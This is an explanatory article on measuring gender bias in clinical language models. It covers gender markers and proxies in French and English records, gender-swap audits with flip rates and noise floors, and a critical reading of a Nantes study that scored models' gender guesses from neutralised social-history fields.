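# Gender bias in clinical language models: structured records, free-text notes and gender-neutral wording

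## Where a patient's gender appears in a medical record

A clinical language model shows gender bias when its output differs between men and women in ways that their medical condition does not justify. Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to continue a piece of writing or answer questions about it. Hospitals have begun trying them on clinical tasks such as summarising notes, suggesting diagnoses and giving emergency patients a triage score, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), which sets how soon staff see them. For most of these tasks, the patient's record is the only information the model has about the patient. Gender appears in more places in the record than the box marked "Sex", and whether it affects the output depends first on where it appears.

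### One patient in two formats

Free text is the part of a record that staff write in ordinary sentences, such as a nurse's note or a social history (the passage on how the patient lives). A structured record holds the same kind of information in labelled fields (key-value pairs), such as "Employment: retired". Records usually mix the two. *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) used emergency records from Bordeaux that had a table of vital signs, age and administrative sex alongside a written note on symptoms and history.

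An invented patient shows the difference. In free text, her record might read:

> Mrs Carter, 68, is a retired nurse. She lives with her husband in a ground-floor flat and has two children. She gave up smoking ten years ago and takes alendronate for osteoporosis. Today she fell and hurt her left wrist.

The table below turns the note into fields and tracks the clues to her gender.

| Free text | Structured record | Clue to gender |
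|---|---|---|
| "Mrs", "she", "her" | Sex: female | Explicit marker in both |
| "retired nurse" | Employment: retired; Last occupation: nurse | Proxy in both |
| "lives with her husband" | Living situation: with others; Marital status: married | Explicit marker in the note, gone from the fields |
| "has two children" | Children: yes | Hardly any |
| "takes alendronate for osteoporosis" | Condition: osteoporosis; Medication: alendronate | Proxy in both |
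| "fell and hurt her left wrist" | Complaint: left wrist injury after a fall | None once "her" has gone |

An explicit gender marker is a field, name, pronoun, title, kinship word or grammatical ending that states or directly reveals gender. Mrs Carter's note contains seven words that are explicit markers, and after the conversion the only one left is the sex field. A proxy is a fact that correlates with gender without stating it. Her old job and her osteoporosis are both proxies. *Women do not have heart attacks!* (Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of osteoporosis patients are women. Deleting the sex field would remove the last explicit marker but leave every proxy in the record.

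Converting the sentences to fields changed the format but also happened to drop the gendered words, so it doesn't show that fields are more neutral than sentences. A form with the field "Lives with: husband" would be just as structured and would still reveal the patient's gender. An experiment on French records in four formats separates the effects of these two changes.

The line between marker and proxy is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Auditors generally treat "husband" as a marker, though a man can have a husband. "Hysterectomy" (removal of the womb) is formally a medical fact, yet it indicates a patient's gender about as reliably as "Mrs" does. *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (Minot, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) compared how often each word occurred in the notes of male and female intensive-care patients. Pronouns separated the two groups most strongly,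 but "husband" and "daughter" also ranked high, as did medical words such as "hysterectomy", "scrotal" and, less obviously, "parathyroid".

### Sex and gender

Another hospital might label Mrs Carter's first field "Gender" and offer the same two choices, although sex and gender mean different things. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines sex as covering the sex assigned at birth, legal sex, and biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. Gender is social, and includes a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither, and how they present themselves to others.

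Medicine often conflates sex and gender. Deb and colleagues examined 84 online clinical calculators that ask for sex or gender, and all fifteen that asked for gender offered "male" and "female" as the answers. In *An Environmental Scan of Sex and Gender in Electronic Health Records*, Lau, Antonio and colleagues (2020) report that health records have long used the two words interchangeably for a single binary attribute. *Gender harmony*, a paper on record standards, notes that many systems provide only one field for both. A review of cancer research, *Studies in Cancer Epigenetics through a Sex and Gendered Lens*, found that 84 of 111 studies conflated the concepts.

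Most patients' gender identity matches their sex at birth, so confusing the two in the record does no harm. For a transgender man, a field that records gender identity may hide that he could be pregnant, while recording his sex at birth may contradict the pronouns in the note.

Experiments on language models also confuse sex and gender. Some papers use "sex" and others "gender" for nearly the same manipulation, which is swapping the words "male" and "female" and any accompanying pronouns or names. Ducel and colleagues are unusually explicit that their software detects gender, not sex, because it analyzes wording.

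### Why French notes give more away

"The retired nurse was admitted yesterday" can describe a woman or a man. A French writer has to choose between "L'infirmière retraitée a été admise hier" for a woman and "L'infirmier retraité a été admis hier" for a man, because the job title, adjective and participle all change with the patient's gender.

Every French noun has a grammatical gender, masculine or feminine, which determines the form of the determiners, adjectives, past participles and pronouns that go with it (Doyen and Todirascu, *GeNRe*, 2025). The gender is arbitrary for objects, so "lettre" (letter) is feminine and "courrier" (mail) is masculine. A noun for a person usually matches that person's gender. *FairTranslate* (2025), a dataset for testing machine translation, uses "infirmier/infirmière" (nurse) as its example of a job title whose ending shows the person's gender.

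In French, even the word "patient" has a feminine form, "patiente". *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical reading tasks for language models, includes a task that asks for the words in a French case report that show the patient's gender. The sample answer is the single word "patient". Because clinical texts repeat that word often, software can identify the patient's gender very accurately from grammar alone. Ducel and colleagues checked their gender detector by hand on 350 machine-written French cases and found 7 errors, an accuracy of 98%.

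Grammatical gender in French does not always match the patient's gender. The masculine is also the default, so "un professeur" can mean a teacher of any gender, and a masculine job title is weaker evidence of the patient's gender than a feminine one. Some nouns also keep the same gender whoever they describe. "Une personne âgée" (an elderly person) is always feminine, though it may refer to a man.

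Gender-neutral wording can use nouns like "personne" or double forms, which give the masculine and feminine words together. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, used double forms for occupations in French hospital records, so that a former factory manager became "Directeur d'usine/Directrice d'usine". Three French annotators agreed on the form for each job. The double form fits a patient of any gender, but the occupation stays in the record and remains a proxy for gender.

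### Ways of editing a record

To test how gender affects a model's output, researchers edit the record and see whether the output changes. They can make several kinds of edit, shown here on the sentence "Mrs Carter is a retired nurse and lives with her husband", in a record that also has a sex field.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing the format | Last occupation: nurse; Marital status: married; Sex: female |
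| Deleting gendered words | "Carter is a retired nurse and lives with" |
| Neutralising | "The patient is a retired nurse and lives with their spouse" |
| Swapping | "Mr Carter is a retired nurse and lives with his wife", and the field becomes "Sex: male" |
| Removing the sex field | The sentence stays as it was |

Neutralisation replaces gendered wording with wording that fits any gender and keeps the rest of the content. Deletion is cruder, and Minot and colleagues did it by replacing each gendered word with a blank space. They accepted damaged sentences in order to remove gendered words thoroughly. Neither edit changes what the nurse chose to write about the patient, which may also reflect the patient's gender.

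Blinding is the broader term for removing explicit gender markers, and sometimes other personal details, from what the model receives. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) blinded their records by deleting the whole line that held name, age and gender and changing the remaining pronouns to "they". Age is medically relevant to triage, so a change in the scores after that edit could come from the missing age or the missing gender. Young and Matthews therefore added a second version that kept age.

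Swapping the patient's gender needs the most rules, although it looks like the simplest method. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of triage advice, instructed a model to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", internet-forum shorthand such as "28F", and the kinship pairs mother/father and wife/husband, and to leave everything else unchanged. A swap can also cover only part of the record. To see whether the sex field or the note mattered more, Guerra-Adames and colleagues made one set of records with the note's wording swapped and no sex field, and another with the sex field swapped and no note.

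### Swapped pairs, flip rates and noise

A gender-swapped pair is two versions of one record that are meant to differ only in the patient's stated gender. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different outputs from a model. Suppose an auditor prepares one pair for each of ten patients and asks a model for a triage score for each version. If the two scores differ for three patients, the flip rate is 30%.

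Some patients cannot be included in the sample because their records would not make sense with the gender changed, such as a pregnant patient's record rewritten as a man's. Young and Matthews left 22 of their 9,368 records unpaired for reasons like this.

Some of the 30% flip rate may be due to chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same record may get a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next. To measure this, the auditor runs the ten female versions again, unchanged, and one patient's score changes. This 10% flip rate on identical input is the noise floor. Roughly one of the three original flips may therefore have nothing to do with gender, and with only ten patients, all three could be due to chance.

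Measured noise floors vary so much that a floor taken from someone else's audit is of little use. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented cases through one model ten times each and compared the runs. Yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons overall, but the rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the floor to zero for three of four models on the researchers' own computer, though a model they accessed over the internet still occasionally gave different answers to the same case. Young and Matthews, also at temperature zero, measured a floor of 0.4% for one model on 500 records.

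*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that a flip rate below the noise floor gives no reason to attribute the flips to gender. It doesn't show that the model is unbiased either. Suppose the model recommends intensive care with probability *f* for the female version of a record and *m* for the male version. The two answers differ with probability *f*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *f*), which is the flip rate. The noise floor is the probability that two runs of the same version differ, which is 2*f*(1 − *f*) for the female version and 2*m*(1 − *m*) for the male one. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate equals the average of the two floors plus (*f* − *m*)². If *f* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.6, the floors are 50% and 48%, and the flip rate is 50%. The model recommends intensive care for men ten percentage points more often, but the flip rate is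 only one point above the average floor. An auditor who only counts flips will miss this difference. Recording which version came off worse in each flip gives a much better chance of detecting it.

Models also change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and rerunning the same input cannot detect this. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

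### Three separate questions

Three questions about gender bias need separate answers: whether a model can infer a patient's gender, whether its clinical output changes with gender, and whether that change is wrong. Studies of gender bias tend to conflate them.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested gender inference and the effect of stated sex separately, using 50 cases that clinicians had written so that sex should not matter. Gender inference is a model's guess at the patient's gender from the rest of the record. When forced to choose on records with no stated sex, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%, and all four models in the study labelled every cardiology case male. When allowed to abstain, GPT-4o mini always did. But when the researchers stated the patient's sex and asked for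 five likely diagnoses, GPT-4o mini's male and female lists differed by at least one disease in 78% of pairs, the highest figure of the four models. A model that declines to guess gender can evidently still respond to it. It is unclear how much of the 78% is due to sex, because the study did not report how often the lists differ when sex is unchanged, and the lists diverged more as the temperature rose.

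The third question is medical, and a flip rate can't answer it. When a 25-year-old woman has sudden pain low in the abdomen, a doctor has to consider a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill. A model that listed the same diagnoses for a man and a woman with this pain would be making a mistake. Ngo and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with a model that suggested menstrual problems for a patient recorded as male. An audit that includes cases like these has to keep sex in the record.

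If two patients have the same chest pain, heart tracing and blood results, their sex should not alter how soon a doctor sees them, but in practice it often does. Guerra-Adames and colleagues cite evidence that women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, tend to receive less urgent triage scores than men. A model trained on such decisions may repeat the pattern.

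Many cases fall between these two, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues stress that triage has no accepted standard for each patient's correct score. Where sex is irrelevant, a repeatable difference between the two versions means that one of the scores is wrong, but the auditor can't determine from the difference alone whether the woman's score was too low or the man's too high.

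## One French record in four formats

Converting Mrs Carter's note changed its format and removed most of its gendered words at the same time. Ngo and colleagues partly separated these two changes in a side experiment to their study of French hospital records. They gave four language models 100 social histories in four formats and asked for each patient's gender. Moving the information from sentences into fields barely affected the answers, probably because the fields still quoted the sentences. When the researchers replaced the quotations with "yes" and gave job titles in both masculine and feminine forms, three models' answers moved much closer to "uncertain", while the fourth's moved only a little.

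The four-format comparison tests only gender inference. Ngo and colleagues disagree with earlier researchers who argue that tests of this kind have no bearing on clinical tasks, but this comparison can't settle the matter because no model had to diagnose or triage anyone.

### From phrases to fields

The social histories come from Nantes University Hospital. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) describes how researchers there started with 1.1 million notes on adult patients, kept the 32,666 consultation and hospital-stay reports with a social history section, and drew 1,700 of those sections at random. A physician, an epidemiologist and a language technology researcher then marked the phrases about any of 13 social determinants of health. These are living conditions that affect health, such as work, housing, family situation and tobacco use.

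For determinants with a fixed set of options, the annotators attached a label to the phrase. They labelled both "Veuf" (widower) and "Veuve" (widow) as "Widowed". Other determinants, such as job or income, have no fixed options, so the phrase itself is the information. Many of the marked phrases reveal gender, sometimes where a form's designer might not expect it. The annotation guide gives the example of a patient who no longer has contact with the father of her children under "Divorced", and of a patient pregnant with her first child under "No children".

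From the same 1,700 sections, Ngo and colleagues kept the 958 that gave an occupation and covered at least three determinants. Men made up 52% of the patients in this subset. To build neutral fields for determinants with fixed options, software replaced each labelled phrase with "Oui" (yes), so "Veuve" would become "widowed: yes". Values without fixed options, such as job titles, needed editing by hand. The three annotators who agreed on the double forms consulted PCS-2020, the official French classification of occupations, for which the national statistics institute INSEE provides inclusive job titles. Ngo and colleagues knew that the procedure would lose information and accepted this to remove gendered wording.

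### A retired biochemist

One record printed in all four formats describes a retired biochemistry researcher. The table shows its contents in each format, with the field labels in English.

| Topic | Full text | Filtered text | Extracted fields | Neutralised fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Lives at home with "sa femme" | Same | Lives with others: "Vit à domicile avec sa femme" | Lives with others: yes |
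| Marriage | Only "sa femme", as above | Same | Married: "sa femme" | Married: yes |
| Children | Three | Same | Children: "Trois enfants" | Children: yes |
| Work | "Ancien chercheur en biochimie en retraite" | Same | Retired: "en retraite"; Last occupation: "Chercheur en biochimie" | Retired: yes; Last occupation: "Chercheur en biochimie/Chercheuse en biochimie" |
| Daily activities | Independent | Same | Gone | Gone |
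| Travel | Senegal, Thailand, Tunisia, Madeira | Gone | Gone | Gone |

Filtering keeps only the sentences that mention a social determinant. For this patient, it removes the list of journeys, which hints at his age (he was in Tunisia around 1957) but contains no explicit gender marker. His smoking and drinking history remains.

Extraction breaks up the sentences and puts each marked phrase under its label. The remark about his independence is lost because the scheme has no field for it. The note mentions his wife once, but the structured record repeats this gender marker, listing her both as the person he lives with and as the evidence that he is married.

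Only the last step removes the gendered wording. "Oui" replaces the phrases about his wife, and the double form replaces "chercheur", the masculine word for a researcher. This step also removes some ordinary detail, such as the number of his children. The same rules reduce any smoking history to "current", "past" or "no", so his sixty years at a pack a day could be recorded only as "past".

Even the full note never explicitly states that this patient is a man. French possessives agree in gender with the noun that follows, not with the owner, which is why *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* translates "Vit avec sa soeur" as living with "his/her sister". "Sa femme" can therefore be a man's wife or a woman's. "Chercheur" is masculine, but the masculine is also the default form. Most readers would still assume the patient is a man, and a model that did the same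 would have very strong evidence for it.

### The prompt and its seven answers

The prompt casts the model as a French doctor and asks it to predict a patient's gender from social and professional information. It lists the possible fields and ends with the record. The answer has to be a single number:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Female |
| 2 | Probably female |
| 3 | Possibly female |
| 4 | Not at all certain |
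| 5 | Possibly male |
| 6 | Probably male |
| 7 | Male |

One number gives both the model's guess and its confidence in that guess. Ngo and colleagues chose this method over reading probabilities from inside the model because it also works for commercial models that don't expose those probabilities. In their main experiment, which used only neutralised fields, they ran each model three times at temperature 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the answers. The overall scores hardly varied between runs, with standard deviations below 0.01.

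A model can decline to guess by answering 4, but the prompt tells it to determine the gender. The way a prompt offers the option to abstain can greatly affect the results. When Tsintsiper and colleagues let models abstain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 84% of cases and DeepSeek in 58%. Both tests measure how a model answers when asked for a patient's gender, not whether it would infer the gender unasked while doing another task.

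### A score that cannot exceed 3

Ngo and colleagues summarise a model's answers in one figure, a modified root mean square error (RMSE). For each record, take the distance between the answer *x* and the midpoint 4. Square the distances, average them, and take the square root. Squaring gives confident answers more weight, so a 7 counts nine times as much as a 5 before the root. The score then receives a plus sign if the answers lean male overall and a minus sign if they lean female:

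score = sign of the mean of (*x* − 4) × √(mean of (*x* − 4)²)

They say the score's sign comes from the "mean absolute error", but an absolute error is never negative, so they must mean the ordinary average of the deviations. No answer is more than 3 points from the midpoint, so the score runs from −3 to +3.

Suppose five models read the original notes of ten patients, six men and four women, and the notes contain phrases such as "his wife" and "her husband".

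| Invented model | Answers | Score | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every marker correctly | 7 for the six men, 1 for the four women | +3.00 | 10 |
| Takes everyone for a man | 7 for all ten | +3.00 | 6 |
| Leans slightly male every time | 5 for all ten | +1.00 | 6 |
| Commits itself on one man only | 7 once, 4 nine times | +0.95 | 1 |
| Never guesses | 4 for all ten | 0 | 0 |

A model gets the highest possible "bias" score if it reads every gender marker correctly, but also if it ignores the notes and assumes every patient is a man. A score near 1 is just as ambiguous, because it can come from a slight lean on every record or from complete confidence about one record in ten.

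The sign of the accurate model's score depends only on whether the sample has more men or more women. With 51 men and 49 women, the average answer is 4.06 and the score is +3.00. With 49 men and 51 women, the average is 3.94 and the score is −3.00, although the model has read every record correctly both times. On the original notes of the 958 Nantes patients, 52% of them men, a model that made no errors would be scored as maximally biased towards men.

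Ngo and colleagues designed the score for records without gendered wording, where any answer other than 4 must rest on something else, which they call a stereotype. That name fits much of it, but a job can also be real evidence. If nine in ten welders in a region are men, "probably male" is a sensible guess about a welder there, but a model that gives this answer still moves away from 4. Three of the formats keep the gender markers, so the premise behind the score doesn't hold for them.

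### Sixteen scores

The comparison covered two sizes of Meta's Llama models and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Full text | Filtered text | Extracted fields | Neutralised fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.51 | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.97 |
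| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.48 | 2.48 | 2.35 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 0.96 |

Filtering changed no score by more than 0.03. Comparing the filtered text with the extracted fields best isolates the effect of structuring, because the two formats hold nearly the same information. One score rose by 0.06, one did not change, and two fell, by 0.04 and 0.13. With only 100 records, none of these changes is strong evidence of an effect. On neutralised fields, Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.56 for the 100 records here and 1.65 for all 958, so the choice of patients alone can move a score by about 0.09.

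Neutralisation had a far larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 1.38, more than half, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 0.89. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 0.79, about a third. Llama-3.1-8B's fell by only 0.35, to 2.25, which was still higher than Qwen2.5-72B's score on the full notes with every marker in place.

Each score sets a minimum on the share of answers that differed from 4. A single answer adds at most 9 to the sum of squares, so a score of *s* requires at least *s*²/9 of the answers to differ from 4. For Llama-3.1-8B on neutralised fields, that minimum is 56%, so more than half the time the model named a gender, with varying confidence, for a patient whose record no longer contained "sa femme" or a masculine job title. The minimum is 27% for Llama-3.3-70B and about 10% for each Qwen model. The scores don't show how the answers were distributed, and the real shares could be much higher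 if the models mostly gave hesitant answers such as 3 and 5.

The scores for the first three formats are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B might have identified gender correctly from the markers in the notes and defaulted to "male" once they were gone, or it might have answered "male" to nearly everything. Both patterns would produce high scores in every column. Qwen2.5-72B has the lowest scores on the notes, which may only mean that it answered "probably male" where the others answered "male". Comparing the answers with each patient's recorded gender would settle these questions. Ngo and colleagues had that information, but for the format comparison they report only the scores, and they don't give the number of men among the 100 patients. All sixteen scores are positive, which would mean little for the notes if most of the patients were men.

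Ngo and colleagues published these results in March 2026, when the four models, all released in 2024, were already well behind the best available. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues presented the study again that summer at CORIA-TALN, a French conference on language technology. *Étude des stéreotypes de genre dans les LLM* is a one-page abstract with no new results or newer models. The size of the drop could be quite different in current models, given how much it varied among these four.

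### What the last step removed

Ngo and colleagues conclude that the models "predominantly rely on these markers rather than SDoH [social determinants of health] content" when they predict gender, and that the result validates their neutralisation. The first claim is plausible for the Qwen models and the larger Llama. Their answers had depended on something that the last step removed, most likely "sa femme" in a record like the biochemist's. The claim has much weaker support for Llama-3.1-8B, which kept most of its score after the markers were removed.

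But the last step simultaneously cut the phrases about spouses, put job titles into double forms, and discarded details such as the number of children or how much a patient smoked. The fall in the scores therefore can't be attributed to the job titles alone, or even to gendered wording alone. Sixty years of heavy smoking contains no gendered word, but it may suggest a man, and in the main experiment several models associated tobacco use with male patients. Phrases like "my wife" probably account for most of the fall, but their share can't be measured from this experiment.

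The result does little to support the second claim, that it validates the neutralisation. Ngo and colleagues ran the comparison to find out how much useful information neutralisation destroys. They reasoned that if the loss were serious, the notes would score lower than the neutralised fields, so they were reassured when the notes scored higher. However, a correct reading of "sa femme" pushes the score towards 3, so the notes would have scored high however much information the fields had lost.

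There is also a gap in the design, which shows up when the formats are arranged by structure and wording.

| | Gendered wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Full text, filtered text | Missing |
| Fields | Extracted fields | Neutralised fields |

Because there is no neutral free-text version, the effect of structuring can be seen only in records that still contain gendered wording. There, a phrase like "sa femme" may be informative enough to hide the effect of the format, which might matter more once such phrases are gone. The Nantes results don't show whether a model would guess more or less readily from a flowing description of someone's life than from a column of yes answers.

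Neutral free text is not hard to produce, at least in English. The editing prompt in *Sense and Sensitivity* tells a model to turn "66-year-old male" into "66-year-old patient", "he" into "they" and "man" into "person", and to keep all other medical content exactly as written. The result is still a paragraph with all its clinical detail. French needs heavier rewriting because so many words agree with the patient, but the biochemist's note would survive it:

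> Vit en couple à domicile. Trois enfants. A travaillé dans la recherche en biochimie, en retraite.

In this version, the patient lives at home as part of a couple, has three children, and worked in biochemistry research before retiring. The text has no gendered reference to the patient or the spouse and needs no double form. It also keeps the number of children, which the neutralised fields lost.

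### Masculine labels in the neutral fields

The neutralised fields still contain masculine labels. A married woman's record has "Marié", the masculine form of "married", and a widow's record reads "Veuf: Oui", literally "widower: yes". The labels for divorced, retired and student patients are also masculine. The original annotation scheme avoided this problem because its labels were in English, where "Widowed" applies to both men and women.

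In the biochemist's record, the conversion replaced "en retraite" (in retirement), which fits a patient of any gender, with the masculine form in "Retraité: Oui". All the double forms that Ngo and colleagues print put the masculine first, as in "Chercheur en biochimie/Chercheuse en biochimie", and the prompt always uses the masculine "un patient".

The masculine labels on a form may suggest a male patient to human readers, even though the masculine is the default in French. Doyen and Todirascu cite studies in which people tended to picture men when they read masculine nouns meant to cover everyone, and pointing out the general meaning didn't correct this. It is unknown whether these labels have a similar effect on language models, and Ngo and colleagues didn't test it.

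Men and women receive the same labels, so the labels can't help a model tell them apart. If they do have an effect, it should be to push the model towards "male" for every patient. That could inflate the positive scores in the last column and make neutralisation look less effective than it was. The labels might partly explain Llama-3.1-8B's persistent score of 2.25, but so might the occupations or a tendency to answer "male" when the gender is unclear. An easy test would be to replace "Veuf" with "Veuvage" (widowhood) and "Retraité" with "Retraite" (retirement), and to reverse the order of the double forms in half the records.

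### Telling models to ignore the markers

Ngo and colleagues also left the linguistic gender markers in and instructed the models to ignore them when predicting the patient's gender. About 80% of the Llama model's responses were refusals, 15% were "uncertain" and 5% were "male". Every response from the Qwen model was "uncertain". The researchers describe this trial only briefly and don't specify which size of each model they used.

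The researchers suggest that a tailored prompt could reduce bias with little effort in models that follow instructions well. But Qwen's result seems too good to come from ignoring the gender markers alone. When the researchers removed the markers, both Qwen models still leaned towards one gender on at least a tenth of the records. A model that only ignored the markers should have done about the same, because the instruction didn't cover occupations and other proxies, which were still in the records. With the instruction, however, Qwen stopped guessing altogether. It is more likely that the instruction stopped it from naming a gender, whatever it had inferred from the record.

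Llama's refusals are even less informative because they contain no guess to score. A refusal to name a gender is also poor evidence of how a model behaves in clinical tasks, as the GPT-4o mini results from Tsintsiper and colleagues illustrate. To test whether an instruction to ignore gendered wording protects patients, researchers would have to add it to a clinical task and compare the recommendations with and without it.

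## What models guess from gender-neutral occupations and social facts

In the main Nantes experiment, Ngo and colleagues gave nine language models the neutralised fields from the format comparison for all 958 patients and asked for each patient's gender on the same seven-point scale. Occupation was one of the strongest influences on the answers. Most models leaned towards "male" for manual workers and towards "female" for people in routine office, shop and service jobs. The researchers call these guesses stereotypes, but a critic could call them reasonable inferences from the proportions of men and women in those jobs in France.

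### Nine models and their scores

Six of the models were general-purpose, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other three were medical models. Their developers adapted OpenBioLLM and Med42 from Llama-3-70B, and HuatuoGPT from Qwen2.5-72B. A hospital can run any of the nine on its own computers, which keeps patient data on site. Each model's score is the average of its three runs.

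Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B both leaned male, scoring 2.25 and 1.65 on the bias score, which runs from −3 to +3. Ngo and colleagues conclude that smaller models generally rely more on stereotypes, perhaps because they have less capacity to process the record. The model family seems to matter at least as much as size. In the format comparison, the two Qwen models scored almost the same on neutralised fields, while the small Llama scored more than twice as high as the small Qwen.

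The two Mistral models behaved differently from each other. The researchers suggest that vocabulary size may be responsible, because the older model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens (the pieces it splits text into) and the newer one has 131,072. But the newer model is also more than three times as large and may have had different training data, so comparing these two models can't show which difference mattered.

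The medical models leaned the same way as the general-purpose ones, with slightly higher scores. This is a good reason not to assume that medical training removes gender bias, but it is weaker evidence that medical training adds any. OpenBioLLM and Med42 are based on Llama-3-70B, but the general-purpose model in the experiment was the later Llama-3.3-70B, so the version change could account for some of the gap. HuatuoGPT allows a more direct comparison because the experiment included the model it was based on.

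### How to read an odds ratio

The bias score doesn't show which facts in the record moved a model's answers. To find those facts, Ngo and colleagues compared the guesses for patients with and without each one. Suppose a model reads 20 records, eight of them from manual workers:

| | Guessed male | Guessed female or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Other patients | 4 | 8 | 12 |
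| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The odds of a male guess are 7 to 1 for manual workers and 4 to 8, or 0.5, for the others. Dividing 7 by 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 14. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model guessed "male" at the same rate for both groups.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the job makes no difference and the totals stay fixed. There are 125,970 ways to choose which eight of the 20 records belong to manual workers, and in 3,135 of them at least seven of the eight have a male guess. The probability is 2.5%, below the 5% threshold that Ngo and colleagues used. But the table is so small that moving one male guess from a manual worker to another patient would lower the odds ratio from 14 to 4.2 and raise the probability to 16%.

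Models that guess "male" at very different rates can have the same odds ratio. Ngo and colleagues report odds ratios of up to 17.64 for manual workers. A ratio of that size could mean that a model guesses "male" for 20% of other patients and 82% of manual workers, or for 90% and 99%, in which case its guesses would hardly differ between the two groups.

"Uncertain" answers count as "not male" in the tests for male guesses and as "not female" in the tests for female guesses. A model could therefore show a strong link between manual work and "male" without ever guessing "female".

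### Which facts moved the guesses

Ngo and colleagues sorted the patients' jobs into the six broad groups of the official French classification and added a seventh for homemakers. The "employees" (employés) group is narrower than the English word. Partouche (2024), in *Portrait of professions in France in 2022*, translates it as "basic tertiary employees", meaning people in routine service-sector jobs.

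| Fact in the record | Associated guess | Odds ratios across models |
|---|---|---|
| Manual worker | Male | 1.36 to 17.64, in most models |
| Farming | Male | Most models; no range stated |
| Employee | Female | 1.58 to 7.97, in most models |
| Homemaker | Female | Most models; no range stated |
| Student | Female | Above 5.84 |
| Retired | Male | 1.31 to 2.95 |
| Tobacco or alcohol use | Male | 1.02 to 3.19, in several models |

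There are 126 tests across seven job groups, nine models and two kinds of guess, so around six could be significant at the 5% level by chance even if jobs had no influence. A single significant result is therefore weak evidence. The findings for manual workers and employees are more convincing because they recur in most of the models. An odds ratio of 1.02 for tobacco or alcohol is practically no association.

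Two models with the same score can rely on different facts, so the score alone doesn't show what influences a model's guesses. Both Qwen models tended to avoid guessing gender, but a mention of being married or in a relationship strongly influenced only the smaller one.

The tests also examine one fact at a time, so an apparent association with one fact may reflect an association with another. Retirement is a likely example. Insee's *Professions et secteurs d’activité* (2023) reports that between 1982 and 2022 manual workers' share of employment fell by 11 percentage points and farmers' share by nearly 6. Retired patients are therefore more likely than younger ones to have had jobs that the models associate with men. Ngo and colleagues say they haven't yet studied how combinations of facts affect the guesses.

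The student result is large, but it may be based on very few people, because every record in the sample had to mention an occupation and many students would not have had one.

### Nine people and the same task

Ngo and colleagues also gave 100 of the records, half from men and half from women, to nine college-aged people at a French university. Five guessed readily, while four mostly stayed neutral. The neutral group generally had lower bias scores, with one exception. That person may have given a few very confident answers, which the score weights heavily.

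The human annotators and the models relied on much the same facts. Both linked manual work, retirement and past smoking or drinking to men, and linked being an employee, being a homemaker and living with others to women. The annotators linked manual work to men slightly more strongly than the models did. Med42 linked occupation to gender more strongly than Llama-3.3-70B did, and OpenBioLLM less strongly, so medical training doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken these associations.

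Both people and models associated being widowed with men, although most widowed people are women, who live longer and tend to marry older partners. The label may explain this, because the neutralised records use the masculine "Veuf" (widower) for every widowed patient. If the annotators saw the same label as the models, both may have taken it as a sign that the patient was a man. The neutralisation would then have added a misleading gender marker to the records of widows.

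The evidence for this is thin, since 100 records probably include only a few widowed patients. Masculine labels also can't explain all the models' associations, because the models associated students with women even though "étudiant" (student) is masculine.

The researchers describe the annotator comparison as a proof of concept, and nine young, educated people can't represent clinicians or the French public. The researchers still suggest that hospitals should prefer models "at least on par with humans" in neutrality. That standard is hard to apply when people differ this much, because a model could easily be more neutral than the five annotators who guessed but less neutral than the four who mostly didn't.

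### Stereotypes or workforce statistics

French workforce statistics show how much an occupation can reveal about gender. According to Insee, 29.3% of employed men in France were manual workers in 2022, compared with 8.1% of employed women, which gives an odds ratio of 4.7 between manual work and being a man. In the "employee" category, the shares were 12.4% of men and 40.1% of women, which gives the same odds ratio for being a woman. For farmers, the odds ratio for being a man is about 2.5. Most models' guesses therefore lean in the same direction as the workforce.

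These figures cover people in work, while many of the Nantes patients had retired. That probably makes little difference for the two largest associations. Women held three-quarters of employee jobs and a fifth of manual jobs in 2020, and Insee found that these proportions had changed little in forty years.

A model can have an odds ratio above 4.7 without exaggerating the real difference. Someone who knows that four in five manual workers are men should say "probably male" every time they have to guess a manual worker's gender. Their guesses would be far more lopsided than the workforce, even though their knowledge was accurate.

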